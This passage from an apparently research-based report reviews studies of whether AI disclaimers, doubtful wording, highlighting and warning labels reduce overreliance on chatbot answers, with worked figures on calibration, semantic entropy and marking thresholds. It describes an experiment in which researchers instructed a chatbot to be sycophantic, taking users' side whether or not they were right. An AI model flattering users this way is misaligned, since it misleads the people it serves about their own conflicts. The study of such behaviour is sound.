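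In a second experiment with 620 people, the researchers added a correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence, but its effect did not differ significantly from that of a general warning about AI. Only people who received both the warning and the correction were statistically indistinguishable from those who had never read the misleading article. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people told only to distrust the source may not know enough about economics to see what is wrong with the argument. An organisation can rarely offer such a correction, because if it knew which of its assistant's answers were wrong, it could fix them.

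Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found a similar pattern in live conversations. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic, meaning that it took the user's side whether or not the user was right. A banner stayed above the chat throughout. One version only labelled the chatbot as AI and had no detectable effect. Another warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A third added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

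The two explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made them see it as less objective. They did not significantly reduce people's belief that they were in the right or make them more willing to apologise or change. The effects on trust and on belief differ less than the title suggests. The warnings lowered trust by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09. The confidence intervals for those last two figures extend to about 0.2, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest, so a small benefit remains possible. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the finding extends to notices about factual mistakes, which are less personal than flattery.

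In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) looked at whether disclaimers make people seek a second opinion. They showed 115 people 15 invented exchanges about health problems, seven of them with a disclaimer. Depending on the exchange, between 50% and 89% said they would seek a second opinion after reading an answer with a disclaimer. But about 88% also said so after reading two wrong answers that had none. The researchers did not vary the disclaimer separately from the advice, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, so these differences may have nothing to do with the disclaimers. Participants also only reported what they would do.

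### Why the results differ

The wording may explain the different results. "Check important info" leaves the reader to decide which information is important, whereas the notice that helped on the logic questions told people to verify the advice and adapt it to their own problem. That notice was also part of the assistant's reply, as in the database course, rather than a permanent label outside it. But the trials also differed in their participants, questions and advice, and none compared the two wordings on the same task, so something else may explain the longer notice's better result.

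The task probably matters too, since the same notice had different results on logic questions and on estimating the beans in a jar. A reminder can improve a decision only if the person has some way of finding the error. People can go through the argument in a logic question again, but those looking at a photograph of a jar have little to check their estimate against. Most readers of an article on tax policy do not have the relevant research to hand. This suggests that "check this answer" will help users of an organisation's assistant more if they can see where to check it.

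People also begin with different levels of trust. The medical students accepted 15% of the advice they received, while the control group on the logic questions accepted unhelpful advice more than half the time. A warning could therefore reduce overreliance far more in the second group. But the database students mostly disagreed that chatbots were accurate and reliable, and many still abandoned correct answers because of what the tutor told them.

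Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, show that feedback on an assistant's answers lowers reliance when trust begins high. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for an answer, and they could then change their own. When they learned the correct answer after every conversation, they came to follow an assistant that was always right 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. The experiments did not test disclaimers, but they suggest that people need evidence about the assistant's answers to become appropriately wary, which a general disclaimer does not provide.

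The disclaimers that seemed to work may also have done so partly because they were new to participants, who saw them only in a single short experiment or one assignment. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last once people had seen the same sentence many times. Customers who use ChatGPT at home may have stopped noticing such disclaimers before they first open a company's assistant.

### Whether a disclaimer can make an assistant seem more honest

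Some researchers worry that a disclaimer could do harm, because people may take an admission of fallibility as a sign of honesty and trust the assistant more. Todkar calls this a transparency paradox in *The Transparency Trap* (2026). He showed 52 people short passages on finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in one of three positions or none at all. In their comments, some participants described the disclaimer as a sign of honesty or self-awareness, and one said it increased their confidence in the information.

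These comments show that some people react this way, but not that disclaimers raise trust on average. Todkar compares trust between subjects and between persuasive and neutral passages, but does not report whether it was higher with a disclaimer than without one. He asked people how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, and its position made no significant difference to their answers. The average answer was 3.12 out of 5 even without a disclaimer, so people were evidently not reporting the effect of a notice they had read.

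The randomised trials give the idea little support. Flagging the risks of AI left trust unchanged in the BIT trial, and ChatGPT's notice did not significantly change it in the experiment by Spearing and colleagues. The explicit warnings about flattery lowered trust. An average can still hide some people becoming more trusting and others less.

A label that says only that AI produced a text may carry a different risk. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that such labels made correct science texts seem less credible and incorrect ones more credible, the opposite of what a warning about errors should do. But the labels did not warn readers of errors, so the finding does not show that a disclaimer would have the same effect.

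### The decline of medical disclaimers

AI models were including fewer disclaimers in their answers while researchers were testing whether disclaimers work. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five companies 500 common medical questions, three times each. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor did not count.

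| Year of model's release | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is weak evidence about the industry at that time. The low figure for 2025 is better supported because all four models from that year were at or near zero. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8% of answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them in 2.1%.

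How often the models added a disclaimer depended heavily on the subject of the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines and their interactions. Across all the models, answers about medicines had the fewest disclaimers, followed by answers about emergencies, although a mistake on either subject can be dangerous.

Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave a disclaimer for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, and the average across the four 2025 models is about 10%. Disclaimers for images did become rarer, but the drop was apparently much smaller than reported.

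Later findings are less uniform. Denecke and Gabarron cite two publications in which 70–100% of chatbot answers on health included a disclaimer. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* reports that disclaimers were frequent when researchers asked four chatbots for homeopathic remedies, but that their use varied between chatbots and over time. Some of the disagreement may come from how studies define a disclaimer, since a count that includes "consult your doctor" will be much higher. How researchers access the model could matter too. Sharma and colleagues used the programming interfaces that developers use, so they would not have seen a notice that a company's own app displays around the chat.

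The reason for the decline is unknown. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may be dropping disclaimers to win trust and increase use. In the image tests, models that made more accurate diagnoses tended to give fewer disclaimers, so disclaimers may also have declined as the models improved. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause because they could not see how the companies had trained the models. They also did not test whether patients became less careful as the disclaimers disappeared.

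A hospital or insurer that builds its assistant on one of these models may lose the disclaimer when the supplier updates the model. If the organisation wants a disclaimer, it has to put one into its own interface or instruct the model to include one, as the researchers did for the database tutor, and check after each update that it still appears.

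## Getting a warning noticed, understood and remembered

When a disclaimer makes no difference in a trial, readers may have missed it, misunderstood it or seen no reason to act on it. Researchers who study labels on chemicals, medicines and machinery separate these possibilities with the communication-human information processing model. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) explain in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* that a warning can fail at any of several stages. A person must notice the warning and pay attention long enough to take in the message, then understand it, believe it, feel motivated to follow it and act.

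### Where a small grey line is likely to fail

A small grey line under the text box of a chat window is likely to go unnoticed. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) recommends large bold print, strong contrast, colour and borders. It also recommends placing a warning close to the hazard in time and space, and cites an experiment in which 98% of people noticed a warning fixed to the file cabinet they were using. The grey line is small and faint, and it sits under the text box, away from the answer that may be wrong.

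People can miss a notice even after someone tells them to read it. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people to read news articles, some of which had a statement at the top about how AI had helped to produce them. Six people, three with a one-line statement and three with a full paragraph, later said that they had not noticed or had not read it in at least one session. Among the other 34, eye tracking showed that the one-line statement made people look longer and move their eyes more while reading, but the paragraph did not. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short statement leaves readers with a question it doesn't answer. The recordings covered the whole article, so they don't show how long anyone looked at the statement. The statements also disclosed the use of AI and did not warn of mistakes, so this is only indirect evidence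 about chatbot disclaimers.

Asking users whether they saw a disclaimer will overstate how many did. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of people who had seen an AI label during a chat remembered it, but 29.5% of those who had seen no label also reported one. Suppose 60% of a bank's customers say they noticed its disclaimer, including 29.5% of those who missed it. Then only about 43% actually noticed it.

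Once people notice a warning, they have to understand it. According to Wogalter and colleagues, a complete warning has a signal word such as "caution", a description of the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it and an instruction for avoiding it. "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." describes the hazard and gives an instruction, both vaguely, and leaves out the consequences. An airline could instead write: "Caution: this assistant sometimes gets refund rules wrong. You could lose your refund. Read the fare conditions before you pay." Explicit warnings make people see more danger and intend to be more careful, but long ones put readers off. This warning is also useless to someone asking about luggage, so the airline should show it only where refunds come up.

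A reader who understands a warning may still doubt that it applies to them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason their banner about flattery had so little influence, since people readily accept that a bias affects others but not themselves. Someone who has received twenty good answers in a row has even more reason to discount a general warning.

Their banner lowered trust, so at least some people must have noticed, understood and believed it. If it failed, it probably failed at a later stage, where the most likely obstacle for factual errors is the effort of checking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations of an AI's answer reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

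### How attention fades

People pay less attention to something they see repeatedly, which is called habituation, so a warning that works at first may not work later. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues report that activity in the brain's visual processing centres fell sharply after only the second exposure to a computer security warning.

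*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked this decline over a five-day working week. Each day, 15 people lay in a brain scanner and rated the severity of security warnings while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each warning appeared four times a day. The average number of points where people's eyes rested fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. It faded more slowly for the half of the warnings that kept changing their appearance, by turning red, gaining a symbol, wobbling or growing larger.

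The researchers then tested whether people also stopped obeying warnings. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded three apps every weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a message listed the permissions the app wanted. The students were told to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data. At the start they rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students whose messages always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose messages kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

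Fading attention may not explain the whole decline. The researchers had checked that the apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning came to no harm and may have concluded that the warnings could safely be ignored. Customers of a usually accurate assistant could conclude the same about its disclaimer. But the students who saw changing messages stayed more careful even though their apps were just as safe, so the appearance of the warning evidently mattered too.

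### How far this carries over to chat

Unlike a chat disclaimer, the security messages interrupted the download and required the student to accept or reject the app. A line under a text box doesn't interrupt anything, so it probably gets less attention from the start. The security messages also contained new information each time, because every app asked for different permissions. A student who stopped reading them through habituation missed that information, whereas someone who has already read a fixed disclaimer loses only the reminder.

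People who have seen a notice many times may miss a change to it. In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, cited by Vance and colleagues, people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. A bank that adds "do not rely on this assistant for mortgage deadlines" to its usual disclaimer therefore can't assume that regular customers will see the new words.

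Repeated warnings in everyday chat have been studied much less. In the two-week field study reported in *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude a browser extension that used a second AI model to check each answer for problems such as possible hallucination, overconfidence and flattery. The extension recorded problems without showing them in the first week, then displayed a small coloured label under flagged answers in the second. It flagged 44% of answers that second week, about 34 per person.

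Of the 45 participants, 44 said the labels had made them more aware of possible harms. But they asked for sources, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged answers when the labels were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, which was not a significant difference. The study had no control group and did not count checks that people made outside the chat. Participants could earn up to $40 extra for rating the labels, so they probably gave them more attention than ordinary users would, but a week of frequent reminders still produced no clear increase in scrutiny.

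### Choosing the moment

An organisation can explain the assistant's limits before anyone uses it, as GOV.UK Chat does with its onboarding messages. There is room for examples then, and users don't yet have an answer to distract them. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested short lessons on asking ChatGPT about health. They analysed answers from 592 Australians who had used ChatGPT but had not been to university. One group watched an animation, another saw a set of images and a control group saw neither. Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT about various health situations.

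| Group | Intention to ask in higher-risk situations (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| No lesson | 3.12 |
| Images | 2.69 |
| Animation | 2.42 |

The lessons did not change intentions for lower-risk situations, which suggests that people learned to be selective instead of avoiding ChatGPT altogether. But the trial measured only intentions, so it does not show whether people later asked fewer risky questions, or whether those who did ask were better at spotting a wrong answer. An experiment by Puppart and Aru, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, casts doubt on the second, because a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce overreliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. A lesson also takes time before people get any help, and they have to remember it when an error appears days or weeks later.

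A notice at the start of each chat is quicker to read and repeats the reminder, but it scrolls out of view as the conversation grows. Keeping it on screen prevents this but gives people more opportunity to get used to it. Microsoft's *Hugging Chat*, a design example from February 2024, recommends a fixed disclaimer, "Generated content may be inaccurate or false", to make a system's limits clear. Microsoft adds that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them with the system's actual users.

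A notice beside every answer is as close as possible to any error, but it is also repeated most often. If the assistant is right nine times in ten, nine of every ten notices accompany a correct answer, and users soon have good reason to ignore them. Each notice also lengthens the reply, which matters on a phone.

The remaining option is to show the warning just before a consequential step, such as paying, submitting a form or cancelling a policy. The warning is then close to the harm, appears less often and can specify what to check. Moffatt was booking on Air Canada's own website, so the airline could have displayed the bereavement rule before taking payment. It would have had to connect the chatbot to the booking system and recognise which conversations mattered. It would also have needed a different solution for customers who read the answer online and then booked by telephone. This placement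 has the best support from general warning research, but those experiments involved physical products, not chatbots, so an organisation should still test it.

Todkar's small survey adds little to this. He found that a disclaimer's position made no significant difference, and he suggests that people have learned to ignore banners on AI texts, but he did not measure where they looked.

### Changing the notice or requiring a click

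The app-store experiment supports changing a warning's appearance from time to time. But the students who saw changing messages still became less careful, so variation only slows the decline. The researchers varied colours, layout and movement but kept the wording around the permissions the same, so rotating differently worded disclaimers might not have the same effect. Each version also needs testing, translation and perhaps legal approval. If a notice turns red just for novelty, users may reasonably but wrongly think that this answer is riskier than the last one.

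Another way to get attention is to require a response. Wogalter and colleagues report that people notice, remember and obey a warning more often if they have to move it physically before they can use the product. The software equivalent seems to be a pop-up that users must dismiss. The best recent test of one had discouraging results. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 669 people wrote paragraphs about political issues and then edited AI-written versions until these reflected their views. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing, and again before choosing which version they preferred. Depending on the group, the pop-up described unwelcome effects (such as AI making their opinions seem more extreme), welcome effects (such as clearer writing), or both.

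Writers who saw no pop-up edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own 57.8% of the time. None of the pop-ups significantly changed either figure. Writers who saw a pop-up may have read it and decided that better prose was worth some distortion. Users wouldn't accept a wrong refund deadline for the same reason. Still, the result shows that an organisation can't treat a click on "I understand" as evidence that the user will be more careful.

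### Forcing people to think first

A cognitive forcing function goes further than a click by interrupting quick judgement and making the person think about the decision itself. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), when chatbots built on language models were not yet common. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a similar-tasting replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, identifying the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

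When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people working without AI got 49% right on the same questions. Across all questions, the forcing designs did no better than immediate suggestions. The reported averages imply that correct choices fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the benefit.

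Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit varied with need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs helped both high and low scorers identify the right ingredient. But only high scorers became significantly better at the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, versus 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though not significantly so. An organisation that chose between designs by user ratings would probably drop the forcing designs.

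Later tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people using a generative AI writing tool that drew up a plan along with each draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered what-if questions about changing a key step, some did both and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort, but participants found the what-if questions more helpful. Combining the two had no clear advantage.

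The implicit answers that Bo and colleagues tested also forced people to think, by leaving out the conclusion. They made people less likely to accept good advice as well as bad. *AI Watchdog* describes a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three designs meant to make people think failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, most markedly among people with a low need for cognition.

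Pauses also take up users' time. If an assistant is wrong once in ten answers and each answer involves a 30-second wait, users would wait 300 seconds for each wrong answer they received. If the wait lowered acceptance of wrong answers by the same 16 percentage points, they would wait about 31 minutes for each error they avoided. That may be worthwhile before someone buys a ticket they can't return, but not when they are asking about opening hours.

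## Marking the answers most likely to be wrong

Unlike a general disclaimer, a targeted warning can show users which answers to check. It usually takes one of three forms. The assistant can express doubt in its wording, for instance by opening with "I'm not sure, but". The interface can highlight the least certain words or figures. Or a notice can name a subject the assistant often gets wrong, such as refunds for cancelled flights.

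For doubtful wording and highlighting, software has to estimate, while the user waits, how likely each answer is to be wrong. To show a notice about a subject, the organisation needs a record of the assistant's past errors and a way to recognise questions on that subject.

### Where the estimate of doubt comes from

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities can serve as a measure of confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave models multiple-choice questions, took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and rescaled them to add up to 1. For short-answer questions, they gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

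Token probabilities are easy to obtain when the supplier provides them, but a low one may mean only that there were several good ways to word the answer. Suppliers also don't always provide them. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, had to use GPT-3 for an experiment on highlighting because they could not get token probabilities from the newer GPT-3.5.

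Another method compares repeated answers to the same question. The software groups the answers by meaning and calculates their semantic entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If an assistant gives a 90-day refund deadline ten times out of ten, the entropy is 0. If it gives 90 days five times and 30 days five times, the entropy is 0.69. Differences in wording don't affect the result, but the organisation has to pay for several answers to each question. The method also misses errors that the model makes consistently, because an assistant that gives the same outdated rule every time has an entropy of 0.

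The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model, but Steyvers and colleagues cite research that found it less accurate than using token probabilities. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues cite two studies which found that earlier models' expressions of confidence and doubt matched their accuracy poorly.

When an assistant searches the organisation's own documents and finds nothing relevant, that is another sign that its answer may be wrong. The software can then warn the user that the answer has no source. The warning is easy for customers to understand, but it misses cases where the search finds the wrong passage, such as a Scottish rule for someone in Wales. Blanchard and colleagues think an organisation's assistant is unlikely to disclose a missing source unprompted, so the organisation would have to build the warning in.

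### Why a well-calibrated model can still mark the wrong answers

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure this by sorting answers into bands of similar confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in band − accuracy in band|

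Marking the answers most likely to be wrong requires discrimination, meaning that wrong answers get lower confidence scores than right ones. Good calibration is not enough. An assistant that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of 0, but its right and wrong answers all get the same score. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

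*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that discrimination is still the weak point of current models. It cites results by Farquhar and colleagues that show an average AUC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 model-task combinations. It also gives an example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would lose at least 375 right ones to remove about 230 wrong ones. If the organisation marked these answers instead of withholding them, more than 60% of the marks would be on right answers.

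An AUC of 0.79 gives a rough forecast for an assistant that produces 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that marks 90 right answers will also mark about 44 wrong ones. A threshold that marks 60 wrong answers will also mark about 170 right ones. More marks also give users more chances to get used to them. An organisation can replace this forecast with real figures by checking a sample of its assistant's answers by hand and trying different thresholds.

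### How people respond to doubtful wording

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested phrases for introducing an answer to a trivia question. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

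An assistant's usual wording conveys little of the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct, judging only by its explanations. Some saw the model's usual explanations, and others saw explanations of varying lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

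The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the judgements in which a participant happened to see doubtful wording with a low-confidence answer, or confident wording with a high-confidence one.

| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | Users, usual wording | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
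| GPT-3.5: AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2: calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2: AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini: calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini: AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With matched wording, people came much closer to the models' own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the low- and high-confidence thresholds that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, users' AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still better than 0.589. Nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose wording followed its confidence.

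Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also had to choose an answer themselves. Matched wording helped them judge the model's answers but did not make their own choices more accurate, because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

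Warnings are more useful to people who can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most also saw answers collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, which was first-person in one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal in the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems").

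| | No doubt expressed | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy compared with expressing no doubt. The effects of impersonal doubt were smaller and could be due to chance. But the two kinds of doubt did not differ significantly on either measure, so the experiment is weak evidence that an assistant should use "I". Participants' comments suggest why first-person doubt might work better. About 21% of those who saw it attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw the impersonal version, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again (2.91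 out of 5, against 3.25 with no doubt and 3.36 with impersonal doubt).

Expressions of doubt encouraged some people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported basing their decision on their own web search for 34.1% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of the others.

The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong. This makes it possible to estimate how accurately an organisation would have to target doubt for it to help. When the AI was wrong, first-person doubt raised the share of participants who answered correctly from 43.6% to 52.0%. When the AI was right, it lowered that share from 92.2% to 89.2%. If participants' mistakes are equally harmful in both cases, first-person doubt is worth expressing when more than about 26% of the answers that carry it are wrong. For impersonal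 doubt the figure is about 43%, because it led participants to lose more right answers. In the forecast above, 44 of 134 marked answers (33%) were wrong, which is enough to justify first-person doubt but not impersonal doubt. These thresholds are rough because they rest on an exploratory analysis of only eight questions.

### Highlighting the doubtful figure

Highlighting can point to the specific figure that needs checking, whereas wording that expresses doubt usually applies to a whole answer. Spatharioti and colleagues tested highlighting with 120 people who were choosing between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, and participants used an AI search tool to find the measurements. For one group, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if its token probability was 50% or less. A second group also saw the other measurements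 highlighted in green, and a third saw no highlighting.

The AI was mostly accurate on the first two pairs of cars, and all three groups did well. On the third pair, it tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car. There, 26% of people without highlighting chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlighting and 58% of those who saw red and green.

Records of what people typed show how this happened. Some people began by asking the tool to compare the two cars on both measurements. Those who saw highlighting followed up 5 of 24 times on the second pair and 15 of 31 times on the third. Of the 19 people without highlighting who began this way, only two followed up on either pair, and all 19 got the third pair wrong. Highlighting therefore led to extra checking mainly where it was needed. It did not significantly change how reliable people thought the tool was.

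The experiment was unusually favourable to highlighting. The researchers chose an error that the model was likely to make with low confidence, so the wrong figure was likely to turn red. They also gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one on the third pair, so people who asked again could get the right answer from the same tool. A customer who asks a real assistant again may get the same wrong figure.

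Highlighting worked less well when Bo and colleagues tested it on logic questions, where it reduced acceptance of good advice as well as bad. This may be because their participants could not look anything up, and a doubtful word in an argument is harder to check than the cargo space of a car. The choice of what to highlight matters too. Spatharioti and colleagues cite an experiment with programmers by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which highlighting the code that people were likely to edit worked better than highlighting low-probability tokens.

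### Naming the subjects where the assistant fails

A notice that the model is weak on a subject can cover errors the model makes consistently and with high confidence, because the notice is based on test results instead of the model's own confidence scores. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such notices with 225 people. The tasks were to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images and identify birds. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI's suggestions, and some also saw notices about its weaknesses.

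The AI was simulated, so the researchers controlled its errors. Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only 3 of the 10 from two difficult categories, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The notices appeared on those 10 items and gave the AI's accuracy for the item's category, for example that it confused two kinds of bird 80% of the time.

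People who saw the notices did better than people working alone by about 14 percentage points on the reviews and 8 on the birds. On the satellite images, where people working alone already got about 90% right, the difference was not significant. But the notices did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks compared with the AI's suggestions alone. Blanchard and colleagues' review describes the notices as improving error verification and appropriate reliance in all three areas, which is more than these results support.

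The notices clearly helped with one category, two species of woodpecker. People working alone could tell the species apart by looking, but those who saw the AI's suggestions without the notices often followed its mistakes. The notices prompted people to look for themselves. On the hotel reviews, people had no comparable way to check, and the notices did not significantly improve accuracy on the items where they appeared. In one category the AI was right only 20% of the time, so participants could have been right 80% of the time by reversing its verdict, but they evidently did not do this consistently.

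Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping such notices short, limiting them to common or serious failures, and making clear what the user should do. An error rate as high as 80% on a subject would be a reason to stop an assistant answering questions about it, so a more useful test would involve subjects where it fails perhaps one time in four. It is also unclear whether people are naturally more careful about some subjects than others, because none of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared a high-risk subject with a low-risk one.

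### What happens to the answers without a mark

Marking some answers may make people trust the rest more, including unmarked wrong answers. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). They showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false ones had a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. Compared with a control group, these participants rated those six as somewhat less accurate and the headlines without warnings as more accurate. The researchers show that this can be rational, because if a checker marks some false headlines, the absence of a mark is weak evidence that a headline is true.

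A second experiment measured how willing 1,568 people were to share stories on social media. According to Engineers Ireland's *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*, people considered sharing 29.8% of false stories when no stories had labels. When some stories had labels, they considered sharing 16.1% of the labelled false stories and 36.2% of the unlabelled false ones.

The same thing could happen with an assistant. Suppose it gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and users accept 80% of both. After the organisation introduces marks, users accept 50% of marked answers and 90% of unmarked ones. The result depends on how many of the wrong answers have a mark:

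| Answers with a mark | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 720 |
| 60 wrong, 90 right | 66 | 774 |
| 44 wrong, 90 right | 72 | 774 |
| 20 wrong, 90 right | 82 | 774 |

If marks appear on 60 wrong answers, users accept 30 of those and 36 of the 40 unmarked ones, 66 in all. If marks appear on only 20, users accept 10 of those and 72 of the other 80, which is two more errors than with no marks at all. The minimum share of wrong answers that needs a mark is

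(acceptance of unmarked answers − acceptance before marking) ÷ (acceptance of unmarked answers − acceptance of marked answers)

In this example, the minimum is (90 − 80) ÷ (90 − 50), or 25%. For the false news stories, it is about 32%. An assistant with an AUC of 0.79 would exceed the 25% minimum if the forecast of 44 marked errors is correct.

Even the poorly placed marks lead users to accept 54 more right answers. The two extra wrong answers they accept outweigh this benefit only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 27 times as harmful as losing a right one. That could be true of advice about medicines, but probably not of advice about luggage. Users also can't see how well the marks work. When 60 wrong answers are marked, 95% of the unmarked answers are right, so it makes sense to trust them more. When only 20 are marked, 91% of the unmarked answers are right, which is hardly better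 than the assistant's overall accuracy of 90%.

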